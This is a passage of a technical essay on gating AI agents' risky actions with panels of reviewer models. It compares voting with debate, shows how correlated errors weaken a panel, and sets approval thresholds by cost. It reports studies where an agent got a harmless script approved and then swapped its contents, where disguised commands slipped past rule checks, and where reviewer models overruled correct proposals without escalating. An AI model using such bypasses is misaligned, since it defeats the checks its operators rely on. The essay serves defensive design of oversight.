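Most of the improvement came from collecting several answers. For Qwen, voting's lead over debate depends entirely on a simple arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. Without that test, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting stays about 2.5 points ahead even without it. Debate wasn't always harmful, but it rarely improved much on voting, which took less computation.

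Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents treat their peers' answers as extra votes. Suppose an agent starts with the equivalent of three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, or 60% confidence in the right answer. It then reads answers from five peers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, that adds three right votes and two wrong ones, so the agent's expected confidence is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), still 60%. Any one discussion may raise or lower the agent's confidence, but the average change is zero, a property that defines what mathematicians call a martingale.

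The model does not include agents that check an argument and find it sound. Discussion is more useful when reviewers can check each other's reasoning, as in the maths example from Ruan and colleagues, where the two agents that changed their answers could verify the third agent's argument line by line.

Discussion helps less when nothing in it proves who is right. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case, which resembles a reviewer's task in this respect, by asking the agents in a failed system to identify which component had caused the failure. In the simplest successful version, each agent assessed the session alone and then voted privately. This beat a single evaluating model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents also read one another's assessments and questioned each other, they beat it in eight. Sharing the assessments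 made agents converge on the same component, often the wrong one. The questioning broke up that convergence but didn't restore the lost accuracy.

### When most reviewers start out wrong

Debate is most dangerous on questions that most agents initially get wrong. In *One Axis, No Brake*, a July 2026 preprint, Hu (also first author of the safety-panel study) had groups of models answer multiple-choice questions and revise their answers over three rounds. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right ended with the correct consensus on 71% to 100% of questions, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the ranges were 94% to 100% and 0% to 36%.

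Increasing the number of agents from six to 24 made no difference. A group of three different models ended up less accurate than its best member in every run. When a minority had the right answer, the others usually outvoted it, though few questions were suitable for testing this.

A short calculation shows where a group tips. Let p be the share of agents that start out right, and let μ be the share of wrong agents that give the same wrong answer. If everyone joins the largest bloc, the right answer wins when p is greater than μ × (1 − p), or

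p > μ / (1 + μ)

With Hu's measured value of 0.61 for μ, the tipping point is about 38%. Hu's full version, which also adjusts for confidence, gives 36% to 39%, close to where the real groups tipped. A gate has a higher tipping point because reviewers can only approve or reject. All the reviewers who are wrong therefore give the same answer, so μ is 1 and at least half of the reviewers must start out right. If most reviewers wrongly think a deletion is safe, discussion will tend to persuade the rest to approve it too.

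Hu shows why it is hard to keep agents' good changes of mind and discard the bad ones. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter for harmful changes has to detect whether that answer was right. Hu tested how well models' confidence and internal activity indicated this, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. One filter based on confidence blocked about 95% of harmful changes, but it also blocked most of the helpful ones.

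Hu's groups were small, and most of their agents came from one model family. The agents saw how many peers had chosen each answer but saw no arguments. Accuracy can also fall during a debate for reasons other than peer pressure. In one *Silent Dissent* (2026) analysis, 648 agents had the right answer after the first round of debate. Of these, 414 later switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and only two adopted a peer's answer. The paper does not explain the drop in accuracy.

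### New information and repeated opinion

A second approval is strong evidence only if the reviewer might have objected. In the earlier example, each reviewer approved 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, so one approval multiplied the odds that an output was good by 9.5. Suppose the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, copies it half the time, and otherwise judges independently. Once the first has approved, the second approves 97.5% of good outputs (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) and 55% of bad ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10). Its approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.8. If it always copied, the multiplier would be 1, and its vote would add no information.

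A new fact is different because the other reviewers can check it. In the replica example, "I think this is unsafe" gives the panel one more opinion, while a list of three open transactions and their start times shows the panel something the monitoring service missed. Even a reviewer that gives no weight to its colleagues' opinions has reason to change its vote after confirming that list. Hu similarly concludes that a group escapes a shared mistake by consulting a source outside the conversation, such as a tool, a document or an independent check.

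*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) studies agents that all receive some of the same search results, while each also has documents that only it has found. In every round, an agent gives a private answer, publishes an answer to the group and may share one of its own documents. This lets the researchers distinguish an agent that has learned something from one that has merely gone along with the others in public. The paper reports that the group gains less from discussion when agents keep their disagreement to themselves.

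Sharing a fact makes the agents less independent, because it gives them one more input in common. Three approvals given after a discussion may therefore rest on fewer separate sources than three given before it.

### Sealed votes first, discussion afterwards

A gate can keep the benefits of discussion by letting reviewers see each other's votes only after it has collected them all. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) describes interviews in which human groups work this way. Each person privately picks a card showing their judgment, and they all reveal their cards at once before explaining their choices. The method also changes who speaks first from round to round, and sometimes starts with whoever dissented.

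For the replica, the software would first remove anything from the proposal that could steer reviewers toward a conclusion, such as the proposing agent's confidence, its rank, or a note that another team has already agreed. The verdicts must stay hidden too, because in Hu's experiments, groups got locked into wrong answers just as often when agents couldn't see how confident their peers were.

Each reviewer then works separately, as in He and Yu's prototype, and submits a verdict, its reasons and a list of the evidence it used. The software stores all three where no reviewer can read or change them. When the last vote arrives, the software opens all the submissions at once and applies the k-of-n rule. If reviewers coordinate their verdicts some other way, their votes can't be assumed to be separate, even if they were sealed.

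Discussion can begin once the votes are on record. It is most useful when the panel has split, because the dissenter may have information the others lack. The reviewers should exchange evidence before opinions, and the dissenter should probably go first. Hu found that models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers disagreed with each other, so an early objection may make other reviewers less likely to abandon a right answer.

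The operator also has to decide in advance whether changed votes count. Counting them all would bring back the averaging problem. Counting only changes from "approve" to "reject" is less cautious than it looks, because Hu and Qu's reviewers made that kind of change far too readily. Since nobody can reliably tell good changes of mind from bad ones by questioning the model, the rule should depend on whether the discussion produced new evidence.

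Under such a rule, the first votes stand if the reviewers exchanged only opinions. If a reviewer produced a new fact, such as the list of open transactions, the software checks where it came from, adds it to the evidence and holds a second sealed vote. Where possible, reviewers who took no part in the discussion should cast those votes, because the original reviewers have heard each other's views. The new fact should also be able to halt a deletion that already has enough approvals. Otherwise, a 2-of-3 gate would let the deletion go ahead even if the third reviewer had proof that the replica was busy.

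The number of votes also needs a limit. The earlier 2-of-3 gate with independent reviewers passed 2.8% of bad outputs. If the proposing agent could add minor facts to get a vote from each of three fresh panels, about 8% of bad outputs would pass at least once.

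## How should a gate be built and set?

Semantic Quorum Assurance, the prototype that He and Yu built for cloud operations, is a useful starting point because it turns most of an operator's choices into a formula or a fixed procedure. Its test results look excellent, but they don't show which part of the design produced them.

### From a risk score to a released command

The software first scores how much damage a proposed change could do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The base score is

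base = max(reach × privilege, γ × irreversibility, λ × data sensitivity)

Reach is the share of the system that the change affects, and privilege is the power of the credentials it needs. The operator sets γ and λ between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum instead of an average means that a permanent deletion scores high even if it touches no sensitive data. The score then rises if the evidence is thin or stale:

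risk = 1 − (1 − base) × (1 − η × uncertainty)

For the replica, suppose all three settings are 1, reach × privilege is 0.1, and data sensitivity is 0.3. Irreversibility is 0.4 because engineers can rebuild a replica from the original database. These values give a base score of 0.4. If the only evidence about active queries is one monitoring report, an uncertainty of 0.5 raises the risk to 0.7.

A change with a higher risk score gets a larger panel, a higher approval threshold and a lower limit on the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. In He and Yu's test, the panels had two, four or seven reviewers. The selection procedure ranks eligible reviewers by their track record on that type of change, then by how much variety they would add, then by whether they fill a specialist role the change requires. It adds the highest-ranked reviewer that keeps the panel within its limits on correlation,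 model family and role, and repeats until the panel is full. The procedure is deterministic, so the component that executes changes can rerun it and detect a controller that has substituted a more lenient panel.

The prototype weights its votes instead of using a plain k-of-n rule. Each approval counts as w × c, where w reflects the reviewer's authority in that domain and c is an assurance score between 0 and 1. The software calculates c from past accuracy and the quality of the evidence, not from the model's stated confidence. The output passes if the approvals total at least the threshold. With a threshold of 2.0 and three reviewers of weight 1 whose assurance scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, three approvals total 2.3 and pass. Any two total at most 1.7, so in this case all three reviewers must approve. A reviewer in a critical role, such as backup and recovery, can also veto a change by rejecting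 it with high assurance.

Each signed vote is valid only for the system state recorded in it, so He and Yu keep a separate state counter for each part of the system. With a single counter, any unrelated change would invalidate every pending vote. The executing component checks the panel, the signatures and the total. It does not act during an administrative freeze or if the proposing agent lacks permission.

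These checks are easy to get wrong. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a related system in which fixed rules approve or refuse an agent's commands. Its first version verified the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get a harmless script approved and then replace its contents. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals until Jing made each approval valid for one use. Jing found four defects, all by running the benchmark rather than by reviewing the design. One defect caused the software to refuse too much, which made the system look safer than it was.

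### What the prototype's test found

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios, each a proposed infrastructure change, from twelve families of templates covering container management, databases and access control. They labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to set the weights, assurance scores and correlation estimates, and held out the other 400. The main results come from the 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios in the held-out set, each run five times.

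| Method | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Quorum of one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full design without the diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full design without confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Full design with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

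The 0.3% is about two runs out of 600, but those runs repeat 120 scenarios. Even if the 120 scenarios were unrelated and produced no failures, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%.

The median delay was 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes, at $0.0048 per check, and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, at $0.080 per check. He and Yu compare these delays with a median of 12 minutes for human review, which is assumed rather than measured. They consider the delays acceptable for configuration changes and database migrations, but far too long for routine decisions that a system must make in milliseconds.

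### How much of the gain came from diversity?

The difference between the one-model quorum's 21.0% and the full design's 0.3% can't be attributed to diversity alone, because the reviewers also differed in strength. The one-model quorum used only the compact model, while the full design could also draw on two frontier models and a model specialised in code. The selection procedure also ranks reviewers by track record before it considers variety.

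He and Yu's stress test helps separate the two. They resampled the recorded votes so that any two reviewers' errors had a chosen correlation.

| Pairwise correlation | Full design, false approvals | One-model quorum, false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

In the top row, neither panel has correlated errors, yet the one-model quorum passes 49 times as many unsafe changes as the full design. In the bottom row, the reviewers in each panel always fail together, so diversity can't help, yet the full design passes less than half as many as the quorum. Stronger models, and perhaps better weights and vetoes, must account for these gaps. Higher correlation also raises false approvals in the full design from 0.1% to 8.4%, but the test doesn't show that mixing model families kept correlation low.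 A fairer comparison would use a panel made up entirely of the strongest model, with the same roles and vetoes.

The agents' roles seem to matter at least as much as the diversity requirement. Replacing the specialist instructions with generic ones raised false approvals to 14.8%, while dropping the diversity requirement resulted in 6.9%. He and Yu describe these comparisons as preliminary.

The stress test also controls only pairwise correlation and assumes one pattern of joint failure. Panels with identical pairwise correlations can fail together at very different rates, as Chen's panels X and Y did, so the figures for correlations below 1 are not upper limits.

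Shared evidence is a more serious gap. Every reviewer receives the proposing agent's evidence, plus system data that one trusted component has fetched. He and Yu calculated each scenario's correct label from the same system data, so the data could not be wrong in the test. The test therefore measures whether reviewers notice a hazard that true data reveal, such as a backup volume that holds the only usable copy, but not what happens when the data are false, as in the replica example.

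### Which outputs to gate

A gate is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes through delays and fees. The expected cost per proposal is

p × a × H + (1 − p) × r × F + fees

where p is the share of proposals that are unsafe, a is the false approval rate, H is the harm from a false approval, r is the false rejection rate and F is the cost of a false rejection.

Suppose 5% of proposed replica deletions are unsafe, and deleting a busy replica costs $5,000 in interrupted work. A false rejection costs $40 in rent, because the idle replica keeps running until the next weekly check. Without a gate, the expected cost is 5% of $5,000, or $250 per proposal. Blocking every deletion would cost 95% of $40, or $38 per proposal, so a gate is better than never deleting anything only if it costs less than $38 per proposal.

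The result depends heavily on p. A 4-of-5 gate with the reviewers from the earlier common-cause example blocks about 2.3% of good proposals. Those blocks cost roughly 90 cents per proposal, and model fees add about 6 cents at He and Yu's prices. If fewer than about one proposal in 5,000 were unsafe, the gate would cost more than the harm it prevents.

A gate is therefore most useful for outputs that are wrong reasonably often and do a lot of damage when they are. Besides deletions, these include changes to access rights, entries in a memory that many agents read, and instructions from a manager agent to its team. A read-only query or a draft that a person will edit anyway rarely justifies a panel. Fixed rules can also reject proposals of a kind the company never allows, which avoids paying for models to review them.

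### Setting the threshold by cost

The next table uses the same reviewers. Each wrongly approves 10% of bad outputs, including 2% that fool all of them, and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The table leaves out model fees, which are about a cent per reviewer.

| Rule | Harm from false approvals | Cost of false rejections | Total per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $250.00 | $0 | $250.00 |
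| One reviewer | $25.00 | $1.90 | $26.90 |
| 2-of-3 | $9.63 | $0.28 | $9.91 |
| 3-of-3 | $5.13 | $5.42 | $10.55 |
| 4-of-5 | $5.05 | $0.86 | $5.91 |
| 5-of-5 | $5.00 | $8.60 | $13.60 |

The 4-of-5 rule costs the least, at $5.91 per proposal, but about $5 of that comes from the common cause, which no voting rule can remove. Halving the common cause to 1% would save about $2.50 per proposal, while a perfect voting rule would save only 91 cents if the common cause stayed the same.

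An operator with only three reviewers has to choose between 2-of-3 and 3-of-3. The stricter rule is better if

p × (a₂ − a₃) × H > (1 − p) × (r₃ − r₂) × F

where the subscripts show how many approvals each rule requires. With these error rates, the condition holds when a false approval does more than about 143 times as much harm as a false rejection. Here the ratio is $5,000 to $40, or 125, so 2-of-3 is slightly better.

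An engineer who assumed independent errors would calculate a break-even ratio that is too low, about 95, and would expect a 3-of-3 gate to cost $5.67 per proposal when it would really cost $10.55.

Estimates of harm are usually rough, so it helps to check whether a large error in them would change the choice of gate. If deleting a busy replica costs $10,000 instead of $5,000, 3-of-3 becomes better than 2-of-3, but 4-of-5 is still best.

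With a unanimous rule, the software can also save fees by asking reviewers one at a time and stopping at the first rejection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the number of checks this takes. In the replica example, a good proposal would need an average of 2.85 votes (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) instead of three. A bad one would need only about 1.1, but few proposals are bad, so the total saving is about 8%. The reviewers would also have to wait for one another, whereas He and Yu's prototype runs them in parallel.

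### One strong reviewer or several

The earlier sections' two rules for choosing a panel are to cap the votes that depend on any one provider and to spread the evidence so that no single source can mislead enough reviewers to pass an output. A common objection is that a diverse panel wastes money if one strong model would judge better alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides direct evidence for the objection. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Most of the items asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0% on the first dataset, against 71.8% for the best single model. It scored 77.7% against 84.2% on the second, and 88.7% against 91.2% on the third.

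The best model was known only after the marking, and it was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. An operator would need test cases from the gate's own work to find out which model to trust. The results also concern majority votes rather than unanimous agreement. On the first dataset, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. Some of that improvement must come from easy items, but it shows that a gate can gain accuracy by holding back everything on which its reviewers disagree. Such a gate would also block about two thirds of the items, and the judges were still unanimously wrong on 29.

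*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) found that the value of diversity depends on how a system combines the models' work. Three models from different companies each wrote an answer to 42 open-ended tasks. When a separate panel of judges picked the best answer, it beat a single answer from Claude Opus 81% of the time. When the three models voted instead, the winner beat the single answer 50% of the time, no better than chance. The 81% is probably too high because the judges who picked the answers also scored them. With independent judges, it fell to 61%.

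Maryanskyy and colleagues explain that a mixed team produces a wider range of answers, which helps only if something can recognise the best one. A gate approves or blocks a single output, so it can't benefit from having more answers to choose from. But the finding about votes still applies, because a majority rule can let weaker reviewers overrule a stronger one.

Suppose a strong reviewer approves 3% of bad deletions and rejects 2% of good ones. Two weaker reviewers each approve 20% of bad deletions and reject 10% of good ones, and all the errors are independent.

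| Rule | False approvals | False rejections | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reviewer alone | 3.0% | 2.0% | $8.26 |
| 2-of-3 | 5.0% | 1.4% | $12.92 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.12% | 20.6% | $8.14 |
| Strong reviewer and at least one other | 1.1% | 3.0% | $3.83 |

The objection is correct for the 2-of-3 rule, under which the panel costs more than the strong reviewer alone, but not for the last rule, which requires the strong reviewer's approval. Under any such rule, the only bad outputs that can pass are those the strong reviewer would have passed alone, and the other reviewers may catch some of them. But the other reviewers are worth having only if they catch mistakes that the strong reviewer misses. If both weaker reviewers erred whenever the strong one did, the last rule would cost $8.63, slightly more than the strong reviewer alone.

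Panels do better in some comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that panels usually improve judgments, while debates often make them worse. An operator can find out which works better for a particular gate by running the stored test cases through the strong reviewer alone and through the panel.

### Another vote, or another kind of check

Once a gate has a few competent reviewers, adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model's vote. That check could be a fixed rule, a fresh measurement, a trial run or review by a person.

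Jing tested fixed rules on a benchmark of 313 cases, including ordinary tasks, dangerous commands and bypass attempts. A bypass attempt disguises a forbidden command, for instance by writing a file's location in an unusual way. With no defence, 98.3% of the workable bypass attempts succeeded. Rules and approval checks reduced this to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits which files a program can change, lowered it to 7.7%, but the system also blocked 11.1% of ordinary tasks. The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. In real runs, 5 of 66 attempts had an effect, about the same rate, but they were not the same cases the simulation had predicted.

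Jing also told three hosted models to require approval before any dangerous action. By Jing's count, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 bypass attempts and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. Jing counted a request for human approval as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would grant its own request. A gate would not count such a request as approval, so models would do better as reviewers than these figures suggest. The models and the full system were also tested on different samples of cases. Inconsistency is a clearer problem. Five repeated runs of the same case all agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, while the rules used no tokens.

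Jing concludes that rules and models fail on different cases. Rules can miss a disguised command that a model would understand, while a model can be swayed by wording that sounds like authorisation, which has no effect on rules. Jing did not test the combination, but in Yang's study, described earlier, rules and one judge together missed only 1.3% of dangerous actions.

He and Yu's 34.7% for fixed rules doesn't show that rules are much worse than panels, because their rules received only the structured request and not the evidence about the system's state. He and Yu labeled the scenarios using fixed checks on that state, so a rule with the same access could in principle have matched most of the labels. Before adding a reviewer, an engineer should ask whether a program with access to the right data could answer the question.

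For the replica, such a program could read the database's own list of connections and measure the lag just before the deletion. Suppose it misses 10% of unsafe deletions, mostly because of hazards that nobody wrote into the rule, such as the month-end accounts. It also blocks 1% of safe ones. Used alone, it would cost $25.38 per proposal. If its errors are unrelated to the reviewers', adding it to the 2-of-3 gate lowers the cost from $9.91 to $1.62. Adding two more reviewers instead and requiring four approvals lowers the cost only to $5.91, because the new reviewers read the same false report. The program would help less if the reviewers also overlooked the month-end accounts.

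A trial run can reveal problems that neither reviewers nor readings show. Engineers can run a code change against tests in a copy of the system, or block new connections to the replica for a day before deleting it. A trial works best when it is easy to undo and problems appear quickly.

A human reviewer can ask questions that no one has written down, but is slow and expensive. If an engineer spends $30 of time checking each deletion and never makes a mistake, the human check costs five times as much as the 4-of-5 gate. The human check becomes cheaper when a false approval would do more than about $29,000 of damage. Real engineers do make mistakes, and He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve carelessly, which is a reason to send them few cases.

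### When reviewers disagree

An operator who sends every split vote to a person should also have someone check a random sample of unanimous approvals, because bad outputs that all the reviewers approve would otherwise never reach a person. The three reviewers from the common-cause example would split on about 15% of proposals, and the engineer's time would cost $4.39 per proposal, averaged over all proposals. Even if the engineer always judged correctly, the total cost would be $9.53, only slightly less than the $9.91 of an ordinary 2-of-3 vote. Bad outputs that all three reviewers approve account for $5.13 of that $9.53.

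Agents' reasons for their votes can help decide which cases a person should see. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) sorts cases by whether the agents reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons. In a content-moderation test, this was better at identifying items that human annotators disputed than measures of how much the agents disagreed. The paper leaves to future work tests with different underlying models and with people handling the escalated cases. In the replica example, one reviewer might approve because there are no active queries and another because the active queries belong to a health check. The case deserves another look because the reviewers disagree about whether there are active queries, even though both approved.

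Some disagreements don't need a person to resolve them. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a language for writing approval procedures that separates "warnings" from "blockers". A warning marks a problem the agent can try to repair within a limited number of attempts. A blocker stops the work whatever the vote count, either because only a person can resolve the conflict or because the attempts have run out. A missing lag measurement would be a warning, since the software can fetch it and hold a new vote, while a confirmed list of open transactions would be a blocker.

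Prifti and colleagues also show why software should enforce the procedure. On a benchmark of real software bugs, giving an agent a method as written instructions brought no improvement. When software made the agent follow the same method, with checks and corrections, its success rate rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

Designers also choose how much power to give an objection. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* tested reviewers that could replace a proposal as well as criticise it. On 96 tasks where the original proposal was already the best option, two small open-weight models each replaced it with a worse one 85 times. The study then let a replacement take effect only if the reviewer correctly identified a broken rule and a repair that complied with it, both of which a program could check. This protected every correct proposal and kept nearly all the successful repairs of rule violations, but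 it also blocked improvements to proposals that broke no rule but weren't the best available.

The same study gave the reviewers an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate. One model retained all 48 correct proposals, and the other replaced all 48. Neither escalated in any of its 144 reviews. The tasks were synthetic and the models small, but the result suggests that a gate shouldn't rely on reviewers to ask for help. It is safer for the software to escalate based on the votes and any missing evidence.

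This supports the earlier suggestion that a confirmed fact should be able to halt an output whatever the vote count. An unsupported objection should count as one vote. An objection based on a condition nobody has written down, such as the month-end accounts, should go to a person, because no program can confirm it. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) similarly concludes that models should weigh a disagreement by the evidence for it, not by the label on its source. Instructing models to do this helped when the disagreement was a bare answer, but helped less when it came with an argument. The study tested only stated authority, so it gives no reason to drop weights based on measured accuracy.

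The operator also needs a plan for when no panel can form or an emergency leaves no time for one. For these cases, He and Yu recommend an override under human control, with strong authentication, a limit on how often people can use it, a log of every use and a review afterwards.

### When to measure again

The error rates used to set a threshold come from particular reviewers judging particular cases. He and Yu treat their weights, assurance scores and correlation estimates as measurements that go out of date. Their estimates come from 100 scenarios across three domains, with roughly ten unsafe scenarios per domain, so He and Yu would need better data before relying on these estimates in a live system.

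The clearest reason to test a gate again is a change to a reviewer. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* ties each of its estimates to the model endpoint, date, prompt and settings that produced it, and an operator should store the same details with every test result. A gate still needs retesting after an upgrade to a stronger model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed the smallest Qwen model's verdict 32% of the time, and changed the verdicts of several releases of the stronger MiniMax model 12% to 15% of the time.

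The best threshold can change even if the reviewers stay the same. Suppose a better operations agent reduces the share of unsafe deletions from 5% to 1%. The 2-of-3 gate then costs $2.21 per proposal and the 3-of-3 gate costs $6.67, whereas before they cost nearly the same. A change in costs can also change the best threshold, for instance if the company starts running customer orders through the replica.

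The gate's records are not enough to detect these changes. He and Yu suggest updating the reviewers' scores by comparing past votes with what happened after deployment. However, a blocked deletion never happens, so there is no outcome to show whether the block was right. An approved deletion may also cause harm that nobody traces back to it. To estimate both error rates, someone has to investigate random samples of both blocked and approved proposals.

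The operator must also recount joint errors, which can rise after an update even if each reviewer's own error rate stays the same. If the share of bad outputs affected by the common cause rose from 2% to 4%, the 4-of-5 gate would cost $10.88 per proposal instead of $5.91. The operator can keep using the old version of the reviewer until the new count is ready. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the operator can cautiously assume that the new one always errs together with the other reviewers from its model family.
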